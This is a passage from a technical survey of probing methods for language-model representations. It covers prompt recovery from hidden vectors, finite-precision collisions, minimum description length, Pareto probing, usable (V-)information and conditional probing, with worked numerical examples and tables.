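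They attribute this improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates, the method recovered about 84%, so the extra steps probably account for much of the improvement. When both methods were tested on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and the best version of the continuous method recovered 96%.

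The errors show that information can be present but still difficult to recover. The method failed most often on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and "of". Their input vectors have many close neighbours, so a small error leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits have more isolated vectors and were easier to recover.

Both methods use the vectors of all the tokens, whereas a part-of-speech probe usually uses only one. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but they leave efficient recovery of the prompt from that vector to future work. Both methods also run the language model many times. A probe that did the same would be far more complex than any that researchers ordinarily use.

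### Finite precision

The proofs treat weights and vectors as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store them with a limited number of bits. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore this limit. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the uniqueness result to a model's output probabilities, which also identify the prompt in the idealised case, and raises the same caveat about precision.

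At finite precision, long enough prompts cannot all have different last vectors. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and, at 16 bits each, can hold at most 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,860 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so some of them must share a last vector. This limit does not rule out a different vector for each ordinary sentence, since specifying 20 tokens takes only about 340 bits.

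Rounding can still merge vectors that are close together. Suppose that a computer rounds each of a vector's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ. Each number moves by at most δ/2, so the whole vector moves by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors a distance m apart therefore cannot merge if

δ < m / √d

In Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, and the smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues found between two vectors in the last layer is 0.620. For two vectors that far apart, any δ below about 0.0097 is safe.

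Von Strauss tested rounding on a pool of 100,000 texts. He found no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers. A collision reduces the information about T only if T differs between the colliding inputs, so even these collisions might remove little information about a word's part of speech.

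Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and SIPIT still recovered every prompt from two of these models. This is consistent with von Strauss's result because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network that can still give every prompt its own vector, whereas rounding the vectors merges them directly.

### Vectors that are different but very close

Even when two sequences get different vectors, the vectors can be too close together for a model or probe to use the difference. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that this happens with certain repetitive sequences. They compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If the influence of position fades with distance, the last vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow longer.

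In Gemma 7B, the vectors for a string of about 50 ones and the same string with an extra one were nearly indistinguishable at the numerical precision used. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. This is compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, under which the distance between the vectors is positive at every finite length but can be arbitrarily small. Natural sentences rarely repeat a token 50 times, so the result is better evidence that vectors can get this close than that they usually do.

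A small distance between two vectors also makes them harder for a probe to classify. Suppose a noun and a verb have vectors 0.001 apart, the smallest distance in Llama's first layer, and a linear probe has to give "noun" a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.01 for the other. The difference between its weighted sums for "noun" and "verb" must then change by 9.2 over a distance of 0.001, so the difference between the two labels' weight vectors must have a length of at least 9,200. Weight decay and early stopping both discourage such large weights. Even if training reached them, small changes in the vector would greatly change the probe's output. The probe would therefore do badly on this pair, although the vectors separate the two words perfectly.

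### What follows for comparing layers

The earlier condition for a stable ranking does not apply if both layers preserve everything in the sentence, because then I(T;R₁) = I(T;R₂) and there is no difference in mutual information to detect. With E₁ and E₂ as the fitting errors, the comparison of cross-entropies becomes

H_q(T | R₂) − H_q(T | R₁) = E₂ − E₁

Apart from sampling error, the scores then differ only because of fitting error. The difference shows which layer is easier for that probe to use after that amount of training, not which layer contains more information.

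Liu and colleagues' linear probe scored 96.95% on BERT's sixth layer and 96.09% on its twelfth. If the uniqueness assumption holds for both layers, the twelfth still has all the information about parts of speech that the sixth has, in a form that is slightly harder for a linear probe to use. The input layer's lower score can't be read this way, because that layer's vectors leave out the surrounding words and so do not meet the assumption.

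In a left-to-right model, the equality I(T;Rᵢ) = I(T;S≤i) does not depend on the layer, as long as von Strauss's conditions hold. A word's vectors in the second and last layers then carry the same information about its part of speech, because both identify the same text up to and including that word.

A difference in fitting error also depends on the choice of probe. This would explain why ELMo's second layer beat an untrained network when Hewitt and Liang used a linear probe but not when they used a multilayer one.

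Nikolaou and colleagues also argue that when a probe fails, the representation still contains the information. This is true, within the limits of numerical precision, of properties that the preceding text determines. The tag of *love* in "love is blind" is an exception because it depends on the later words. A representation can contain the information without the model having worked out the property. For example, a vector that identifies the question "what is 37 times 48?" carries all the information about the answer, even if the model has done no multiplication and the probe has to do it.

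A measure of how easily information can be extracted therefore has to specify what extracts it. Researchers later did this by restricting either the family of probes, as in usable information, or the amount of data, as in Bayesian mutual information.

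## Measuring the effort of extraction by description length and probe complexity

Two papers proposed ways to measure how hard it is for a probe to extract a property from a representation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined the probe's errors and the effort of obtaining the probe into a single number, measured in bits. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, kept the probe's accuracy and complexity separate and plotted one against the other.

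### Probing as sending labels

Voita and Titov imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same list of n representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Any regularity that links the representations to the labels lets her shorten the message.

With K possible labels and no learning at all, she can use the **uniform code**, which spends the same number of bits on every label:

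L = n log₂ K

If Alice and Bob already shared a trained probe q, she could do better. A standard code would then need

L = −Σᵢ log₂ q(tᵢ | rᵢ)

bits, to within one bit for the whole list. This is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the labels, so a probe that predicts well gives a short message.

Bob does not have Alice's probe, however, so the description length includes the bits needed to give him the probe as well as the labels. If the probe's bits were not counted, a probe that had memorised every label would shrink the message to almost nothing.

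The obvious way to transmit the probe is to send every weight. Voita and Titov's main probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 66 million bits, roughly 13 times what the uniform code needs for all the part-of-speech tags in their training set. They instead used two methods that need fewer bits.

### The variational code

In the **variational code**, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over the probe's weights θ. Training produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and broad for weights that hardly matter. The length of the code is

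L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σᵢ log₂ q_θ(tᵢ | rᵢ)

where E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the cost of the labels. Training minimises their sum, so the probe becomes more complicated only if this saves more bits on the labels than it costs.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the learned distribution β is the same as the prior, encoding the weight takes no bits. If β is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, it takes about 3.3 bits, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to about 6.6 bits. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours sparse networks, so training also removes unnecessary units from the probe.

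### The online code

The **online code** never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and its training procedure. Alice sends a first block of n₁ labels with the uniform code. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the second block. They then retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and continue until Bob has every label. The total is

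L = n₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ Σ_{i in block j+1} log₂ qⱼ(tᵢ | rᵢ)

where qⱼ is the probe trained on the first j blocks. The cost of the probe is hidden in the early blocks, which are expensive because the probe has not yet learned much.

Take 1,000 labels and 16 tags:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits per label | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing (uniform code) | 4 | 400 |
| 101–500 | first 100 labels | 1 | 400 |
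| 501–1,000 | first 500 labels | 0.4 | 200 |

The message takes 1,000 bits. The uniform code would take 4,000, so the compression is 4. On a second representation, the probe might learn more slowly, needing 2.5 bits per label in the middle block but still reaching 0.4 bits in the last one. The message would then take 400 + 1,000 + 200 = 1,600 bits, a compression of 2.5. A researcher who compared only the probes trained on 500 labels would see no difference between the two representations.

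Subtracting the average code length per label from H(T) still gives a lower bound on I(T;R), but a loose one. If H(T) were 3.6 bits in the first example, the full message would give a bound of 2.6 bits, while the last probe on its own would give 3.2. The difference is the extra code length due to learning, which a researcher estimating I(T;R) would leave out but Voita and Titov want to measure.

Earlier researchers could use probes to distinguish trained networks from random baselines only by shrinking the probe or its training set. Voita and Titov see the two codes as principled versions of these restrictions, since the variational code measures how large a probe the task needs and the online code measures how much data it needs.

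### Real tags and random labels

Voita and Titov first repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real part-of-speech tags with control tasks, in which each word type has a random label. They used ELMo and the Penn Treebank. They sent the labels in eleven blocks, the first containing 0.1% of the data. The uniform code would need about 5,100 kilobits. Each cell below gives the real task first and the control task second.

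| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the first layer, the probe is only 5.6 percentage points less accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but encoding the random labels takes more than five times as many bits. Training with the variational code also produces a smaller probe for the real tags. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random labels.

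On the input layer, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, yet the random labels take 1.6 to 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The accuracies are correct, although Voita and Titov describe this as a case where description length is correct and accuracy is not. The input layer identifies the word, which determines its random label but not always its tag, so even a perfect probe would be more accurate on the random labels. Their code is longer because the probe has to learn each word's random label separately, while words with the same real tag have something in common.

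Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. Hewitt and Liang found that the second layer was the most selective for tagging, but the real tags take fewer bits to encode with the first layer. The rankings differ mostly because selectivity compares the real task with a control task, while this code length covers only the real task. The gap between the online codes for the control and real tasks is 602 kilobits on the second layer and 419 on the first, so a description-length version of selectivity would also rank the second layer higher.

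### Trained and random networks

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained input layer and replaced all the weights above it with random matrices. They compared this network with the trained one on seven tasks. The table shows the online code for the input layer and for the first layer of each network, along with the first-layer accuracies.

| Task | Input layer (kilobits) | Random network (kilobits) | Trained network (kilobits) | Accuracy, random / trained (%) |
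|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 95.7 / 97.8 |
| Phrase type | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 77.6 / 86.4 |
| Dependency label | 175 | 106 | 74 | 90.3 / 94.0 |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 | 93.5 / 95.0 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 | 84.4 / 91.9 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 | 90.7 / 92.9 |
| Relation between two nouns | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 69.1 / 75.2 |

The trained network gives a shorter code on every task. In part-of-speech tagging, a difference of two percentage points in accuracy corresponds to a code that is a third shorter.

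Voita and Titov conclude that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. For parts of speech, this is true if the gain is measured in compression, which is the uniform code length divided by the actual code length, but not if it is measured in bits. Compression rises from 24.5 on the input layer to 38.5 with the random network and 58.8 with the trained one, so the random network achieves about 40% of the trained network's gain. But it saves 168 kilobits, which is 62% of the 270 that the trained network saves. The percentages differ because each kilobit saved raises compression more when the code is already short. On phrase types and semantic roles, the random network adds little by either measure.

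The variational and online codes usually agree. This surprised Voita and Titov, because earlier work on images had found the variational code much less efficient than the online one. An exception is coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On ELMo's second layer, the variational code is slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), while the online code is clearly shorter for the trained network (55 against 65).

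### Stability across probes

Voita and Titov present stability as a main advantage of description length. They repeated the control-task experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of between 50 and 1,000 units. On ELMo's input layer, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but the random labels had a longer code than the real tags with all ten.

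The lengths themselves are less stable than this suggests. On the real tags, the online code for the input layer varied only from 163 to 173 kilobits, but accuracy hardly varied either, from 93.5% to 93.7%. On the random labels, the online code ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits and accuracy from 92.7% to 97.2%. Description length gave the same order every time because the gap between the two tasks was large compared with this variation. None of the ten probes was linear, so the experiment does not cover the kind of probe that Hewitt and Liang favoured.

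The evidence for description length is better for comparisons between layers. With one random seed, the probe scored 97.48% on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on its second. With another, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%, which reversed the order. The first layer had the shorter code with all five seeds and all ten probes.

### Dependence on the size of the dataset

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that description length depends on the number of labels encoded. They plot a probe's expected loss on new data, L(n), against the number of training examples, n. An ordinary probe score is the height of this curve at one value of n, and the length of the online code is approximately the area under the curve from zero to n. If the curves of two representations cross, their ranking can depend on the n the researcher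 chooses.

Their theoretical example uses strings of d random bits. The label is 1 if a fixed subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a one-bit copy of the label that is sometimes flipped at random.

Suppose that d is 100 and the single bit is wrong 10% of the time. A learner that copies this bit needs 0.469 bits per label, however much data it has. With the raw string, each label gives an equation about which positions matter, and 100 independent equations are enough to identify them. A learner that solves these equations exactly uses about 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels and almost nothing afterwards. For 100 labels, the code length is 47 bits with the noisy bit and about 100 with the raw string. For 1,000 labels, it is 469 bits with the noisy bit and still about 100 with the raw string. The raw string gives the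 shorter code once there are more than about 213 labels.

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. The **surplus description length** counts only the loss above the target:

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

with the sum running over all dataset sizes. A simpler measure, **ε sample complexity**, is the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches the target.

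In the worked example of the online code, let the target ε be 0.4 bits per label. Each of the first 100 labels takes 3.6 bits more than the target and each of the next 400 takes 0.6 bits more, so the surplus is 360 + 240 = 600 bits. If Alice had 10,000 labels and the probe never improved further, the description length would grow from 1,000 to 4,600 bits and the compression from 4 to 8.7, but the surplus would still be 600 bits.

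Whitney and colleagues tested the objection on ELMo with the same part-of-speech task. Their figures are in nats.

| Training words | Measure | Input layer | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Description length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Description length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Surplus (ε = 0.1) | more than 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |

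The context-free input layer ranks first by description length with 461 words and last with 474,838. But 461 words is only about 20 sentences, and the first layer ranks ahead of the second at both sizes. This objection therefore probably doesn't undermine Voita and Titov's ranking for part-of-speech tagging on a normal treebank.

The effect lasted longer in an experiment with handwritten digits. An autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits) gave the best representation with 60 examples, by both loss and description length. With 31,936 examples, its loss was higher than that of the raw pixels, 0.13 against 0.10 nats, but its early lead kept its description length slightly lower, 4,898 against 5,002.

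The surplus depends on ε instead of n, and changing ε can also reverse a ranking. In the example with strings of bits, a target of 0.5 bits gives the noisy bit a surplus of zero and the raw string a surplus of about 50 bits. With a target of 0.1 bits, the raw string's surplus is about 90 bits and the noisy bit's is infinite, because no amount of data brings its loss below 0.469 bits. Whitney and colleagues would rather choose ε than n, because ε makes explicit what counts as solving the task. Setting a target also reveals when there is too little data to decide. With 461 words, none of the ELMo layers reached the target, so their method gave only lower bounds. They acknowledge that all these measures still depend on the probe and how it is trained.

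### Plotting accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* raises a different objection, that the variational code depends on the prior. In the extreme, Alice and Bob could agree on a prior that gives one set of weights a probability of one half. They could then encode that probe in a single bit, however complicated it was. The online code has no explicit prior, but the agreed architecture and training procedure play a similar role because they determine which patterns the probe learns quickly.

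Description length gives equal weight to each bit used to encode the probe and each bit used to encode the labels. As the number of labels grows, they account for most of the total, so a complicated probe becomes easier to justify. Pimentel and colleagues don't set a fixed weighting between simplicity and accuracy. They train many probes on each representation and keep the Pareto-optimal ones, those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier.

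To compare frontiers, they use the **Pareto hypervolume**, which is the area under the frontier over a fixed range of complexity. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and there are two optimal probes, one with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.6 and the other with complexity 0.6 and accuracy 0.9. The area is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60. They recommend always showing the frontier as well, because a single number doesn't show where two representations differ.

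They measured complexity in four ways:

- The *rank* of a linear probe's weight matrix W, which is the number of independent weighted sums of the vector's entries that the probe can use.
- The *nuclear norm* of W, the sum of its singular values, which also grows with the size of the weights.
- *Label-shuffled* accuracy, which is how well the same type of probe fits its training set after the labels have been shuffled among all the words. Unlike in a control task, the same word can get different labels in different places.
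- *Fully shuffled* accuracy, which is the same except that the words of each sentence are also shuffled before the network processes them.

The first two apply only to linear probes. For the other two, Pimentel and colleagues trained networks with up to five hidden layers.

### What the curves showed

The experiments tested multilingual BERT, fastText, random vectors and one-hot vectors in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. The English experiments also included ALBERT and RoBERTa, two later models of the same kind as BERT. For each combination of language, representation and task, 100 linear probes and 50 multilayer probes were trained.

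When the nuclear norm had to be very small, one-hot vectors gave the highest accuracy in every language. Pimentel and colleagues take this as proof that simplicity alone is a bad criterion, since one-hot vectors contain only the word's identity. A very simple probe can use little else, and one-hot vectors make that identity as easy to read as possible.

However, the comparison favours the one-hot vectors. They were the only vectors trained along with the probe, and the complexity measures count only W. Much of what a one-hot probe learns about each word is therefore stored in the vectors, where it adds nothing to the measured complexity.

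The comparison between BERT and fastText does not have this problem, because both sets of vectors stayed fixed. The table gives their hypervolumes, with BERT first.

| Language | Part of speech: nuclear norm | Part of speech: rank | Part of speech: label-shuffled | Parsing: label-shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
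| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

On part-of-speech tagging, fastText leads in three languages by the nuclear norm, in one by rank and in two by label shuffling. The differences are small, and the winner is the same under all three measures only in English and Turkish. One reason for caution is that the nuclear norm depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by ten and dividing W by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the probe look ten times simpler.

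Label shuffling has its own bias, since it can make the same probe architecture count as more complex on BERT than on fastText. FastText gives every occurrence of *love* the same vector, so no probe can fit the different labels those occurrences receive after shuffling. BERT gives each occurrence its own vector, so a large probe can memorise the shuffled labels.

### The case for harder tasks

The frontiers for part-of-speech tagging with the multilayer probes were nearly flat, because simple probes were about as accurate as complex ones. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the task is too easy to be informative. They also cited the accuracy of a look-up table of each word's most common tag, which scored between 83% and 87% in four of the languages and 72% in Marathi. A similar table for dependency labels scored between 58% and 68%.

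They proposed full dependency parsing instead, where the probe has to find which word each word depends on. Their parser uses one small network to process a word's vector as a head and another to process it as a dependent, then scores every pair of words. They removed the component that normally lets this kind of parser combine information across the sentence, so any information about context had to come from the vectors.

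On this task, accuracy did rise with complexity, and BERT's hypervolume was much higher than fastText's in Basque, English and Finnish. The difference was small in Turkish, and fastText's was slightly higher in Marathi. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that contextual representations contain much more usable knowledge of syntax.

The gap probably overstates the difference in syntactic information. With fastText vectors, the simplified parser has no information about word order. If *the* occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same vector, so the parser cannot match each one to its noun. BERT's vectors contain the position of each word, which would help a parser considerably even if they encoded nothing about grammar. A randomly initialised network that also mixes in position, like the one Voita and Titov used, would have been a fairer baseline.

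### From the strongest probe to a range of probes

In an earlier paper, Pimentel and colleagues advised researchers to use the strongest probe. *Pareto Probing*, which has the same first author, treats that probe as one end of a curve, because its score alone would reveal little about the representation.

The earlier advice still holds for anyone who wants to estimate I(T;R). With the new method, researchers should still look for the most accurate probe at each level of complexity, because a badly trained one makes the representation look worse than it is. But they now compare representations by how quickly accuracy rises with complexity, which can differ even between two representations that preserve the whole sentence.

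### Ease of extraction in a study of strategic play

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied these ideas to much larger models. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the model has to infer its opponent's strategy from the history of play. They trained linear probes to predict such hidden facts from the model's vector at the last token of the prompt. They report that nonlinear probes and a description-length analysis both supported the conclusions they drew from the linear probes.

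They also measured ease of extraction by training time. They trained probes on Llama's vector from the fifteenth round to recover the opponent's action in each earlier round, and counted the passes over the training data needed to reach 80% accuracy. The first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover, with near-perfect accuracy after about 20 passes, and those in the middle were the hardest. In the idealised case, the last vector identifies the whole prompt, including every action, so the actions would differ only in how accessible they are.

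Training time is a cruder measure than the online code, because it counts repeated passes over the same examples rather than new ones. It also depends on scale, since gradient descent tends to learn faster from directions along which the vectors vary a lot. Sobotka and colleagues found that the opponent's first action was associated with such directions, which may be why a probe learned it so quickly.

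Sobotka and colleagues also trained the same type of predictor, a linear one, on the game information in the prompt instead of the models' vectors. It came close to the probe only when predicting the opponent's strategy, which is roughly the proportion of past rounds in which the opponent chose each action. It stayed near chance on the opponent's type and on the game's Nash equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), both of which are nonlinear functions of the game information. The probes did better on these, so the models must have done some of the computation that a linear predictor could not do from the prompt.

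## Information usable by a limited family of probes

Description length penalizes a probe for its complexity, and a Pareto curve plots complexity against accuracy. A simpler option is to choose the allowed probes beforehand and measure how far the best of them can reduce uncertainty about the property. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea into a variant of information theory for observers with limited computing power, such as probes.

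### The definition

Xu and colleagues start from a **predictive family** V, a set of functions that each turn a representation into probabilities for the labels. The set of all linear probes with a softmax is one such family. The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a function in V outputs some probabilities for one input, V must contain a function that outputs those same probabilities for every input. A linear probe does this when its weights W are zero, because its output then depends only on the bias b.

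The **V-entropy** of T given R is the lowest expected cross-entropy that probes in the family can reach or approach:

H_V(T | R) = inf over q in V of −Σₜ,ᵣ p(t, r) log₂ q(t | r)

H_V(T) is the same quantity for a probe that receives no representation and must give the same probabilities every time. The **V-information**, or usable information, is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

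Usable information is zero if R and T are independent, and optional ignorance ensures that it is never negative. The notation has an arrow because usable information, unlike mutual information, can differ between the two directions. For example, some functions used in cryptography are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. An observer limited to fast computations can predict such a function's output from its input, but not the input from the output.

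If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. V then includes the true probabilities p(T | R), which have no fitting error, so H_V(T | R) equals H(T | R). Likewise, H_V(T) equals H(T), so H_V(T) − H_V(T | R) equals I(T;R).

For a smaller family, let E_V be the lowest fitting error that its probes can reach or approach. A linear probe with a bias term can match the overall frequency of each label, so H_V(T) is still H(T), and

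I_V(R → T) = I(T;R) − E_V

Pimentel and colleagues used the same expression in their lower bound, where they treated the fitting error as a shortfall to eliminate. Xu and colleagues instead make E_V part of the quantity. A linear probe then measures linearly usable information, and the only remaining errors come from sampling and from training a probe that falls short of the best linear one.

In the earlier example, a linear probe scored higher on the toy representation with 0.531 bits of mutual information than on the pair of binary numbers, which has 1 bit. That ranking was correct for linearly usable information, which is 0.531 bits for the first representation and zero for the second.

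Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. Suppose that the logarithms of the probabilities in V always lie between −F and F. Xu and colleagues proved that an estimate from the best fits to N samples is then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, within

4 × (complexity of V) + 2F × √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

of the true V-information. The complexity term measures how well the family can fit random noise in N samples, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best fit, which is realistic for linear probes but less certain for neural networks.

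### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between usable information and mutual information with a message encrypted with RSA. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the message, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But if V consists of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted text has almost no usable information about the topic, while the plain text may have a lot. Decryption can therefore increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it.

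The pair of binary numbers works like a miniature cipher. Treat the first number as the key and the second as the encrypted message, so that the message is "noun" if they differ and "verb" if they match. A function c that compares the numbers decrypts it:

| Quantity | Before comparison | After comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with T | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Linearly usable information about T | 0 bits | 1 bit |

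The inequality holds for an unlimited observer because anyone who can predict T from c(R) can also predict it from R by computing c first. A restricted family of probes might not include this combined predictor. For example, a linear probe cannot test whether two binary numbers are equal, so applying a function c that performs this test can increase the linearly usable information. But a linear function followed by a linear probe is still a linear probe, so no rotation, rescaling or other linear transformation of a vector can increase its linearly usable information.

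In these terms, Alain and Bengio's untrained layers created linearly usable information about the digit. Researchers can also use this measure to compare layers that all preserve the whole sentence. Xu and colleagues had a similar case with synthetic videos of two moving digits. When the digits followed deterministic rules, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not be used to recover the order of the frames. They could still recover the order for frames fewer than nine steps apart by measuring the information usable by an image-prediction network.

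### Usable information beyond a baseline

Researchers commonly measure what a representation R adds to a baseline B, such as context-free word vectors, by probing each separately and subtracting B's score from R's. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) object that this penalises R for lacking information that B already provides.

Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and nine words in ten have only one possible tag. The tenth is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. B identifies the word, which provides 0.9 bits about the tag. R gives the tag of ambiguous words and is blank for all others, which provides 0.1 bits. The separate comparison gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits, although R supplies all the information that B lacks.

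**Conditional probing** gives the baseline to both probes. One receives B and R joined into a single vector, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

In the example, this is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 bits. The true value is never negative, because the first probe can give R zero weight.

Pimentel and colleagues' gain also compares separate probes. Their baseline B is a function of R, so for an unlimited probe the gain equals the conditional mutual information. A probe from a limited family may be unable to extract B from R. The conditional measure gives the probe B directly, so it is at least as large as the separate one.

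### Why deeper layers look richer

Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on representations from ELMo and RoBERTa to predict five properties of English text: coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, dependency labels, named entities and sentiment. They used each model's context-free input layer as the baseline.

On ELMo, the separate comparison gave 0.20 bits about coarse part of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap. On RoBERTa, the gains for the same property can be calculated from the cross-entropies:

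| RoBERTa layer | Cross-entropy, layer alone (bits) | Cross-entropy, with input layer (bits) | Separate gain (bits) | Conditional gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.336 | 0.335 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Between the fourth and twelfth layers, the separate gain falls by 20% and the conditional gain by only 3%. The information that a linear probe can get from the input layer becomes harder to extract in the deeper layers, which lowers the score of a probe on layer 12 alone. When the probe also has the input layer, it needs only the contextual information from layer 12, and it can extract that nearly as well as from layer 4. These results support Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that differences in how easily probes could identify the word were distorting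 comparisons between layers.

The effect was smaller for dependency labels. Their separate gain fell from 0.84 to 0.72 bits between the same two layers, and their conditional gain fell from 0.87 to 0.78. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the input layer hardly changed the pattern.

Training and sampling errors affect these figures slightly. For named entities at layer 8, adding the input layer raised the cross-entropy from 0.168 to 0.171 bits, which could not happen with the best possible probes and unlimited test data. An error of that size is too small to explain the part-of-speech result. The conditional gain measures what layer 12 adds to the input layer. It includes information that a probe can use only by combining the two layers, so it may exceed what a linear probe can get from layer 12 alone.

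### A gain without new information

A conditional gain can be positive even when B already contains all the information in R. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example. The paper studies the routing signals of image models, such as the weights that determine which parts of a network process an input. Adding these signals to a probe on the model's outputs often improves the probe's predictions of whether the model is correct. Researchers commonly take this improvement as evidence that routing signals contain information about errors that is missing from the outputs.

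In the example, B is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R is B². The probability that the model is correct is σ(B²), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Since B determines R, I(T;R | B) is zero. A logistic probe on B alone predicts σ(aB + b), and one with both inputs predicts σ(aB + cR + b).

| B | R | True probability of a correct answer | Best logistic probe on B | Best logistic probe on B and R |
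|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.654 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.654 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.654 | 0.731 |

The true probability is high at both ends and low in the middle, but aB + b can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat. By symmetry the best choice is flat, so the probe always predicts the average, 0.654. With R, the probe can set a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, which gives the true probabilities and lowers its cross-entropy by 0.0257 nats, or about 0.037 bits.

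This gain would remain with more data, or if B were padded with zeros to give both probes the same number of inputs, but it would disappear if the probe family could square B. In Hewitt and colleagues' terms, I_V(R → T | B) is 0.037 bits because squaring, like decryption, is a computation that the probe could not perform. A researcher could correctly conclude that R makes correctness easier to predict, but not that R contains information missing from B.

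### Gains caused by training

Liang and colleagues also tested for false gains in practice. They kept the real outputs and routing signals of six image models but replaced the correctness labels with random draws whose probabilities depended only on the model's confidence. The routing signals therefore could not carry any information about the labels beyond what was in the outputs. They counted a gain when the 95% intervals for the improvement lay above zero on both log loss (the cross-entropy in nats) and the Brier score (the squared error in the probabilities).

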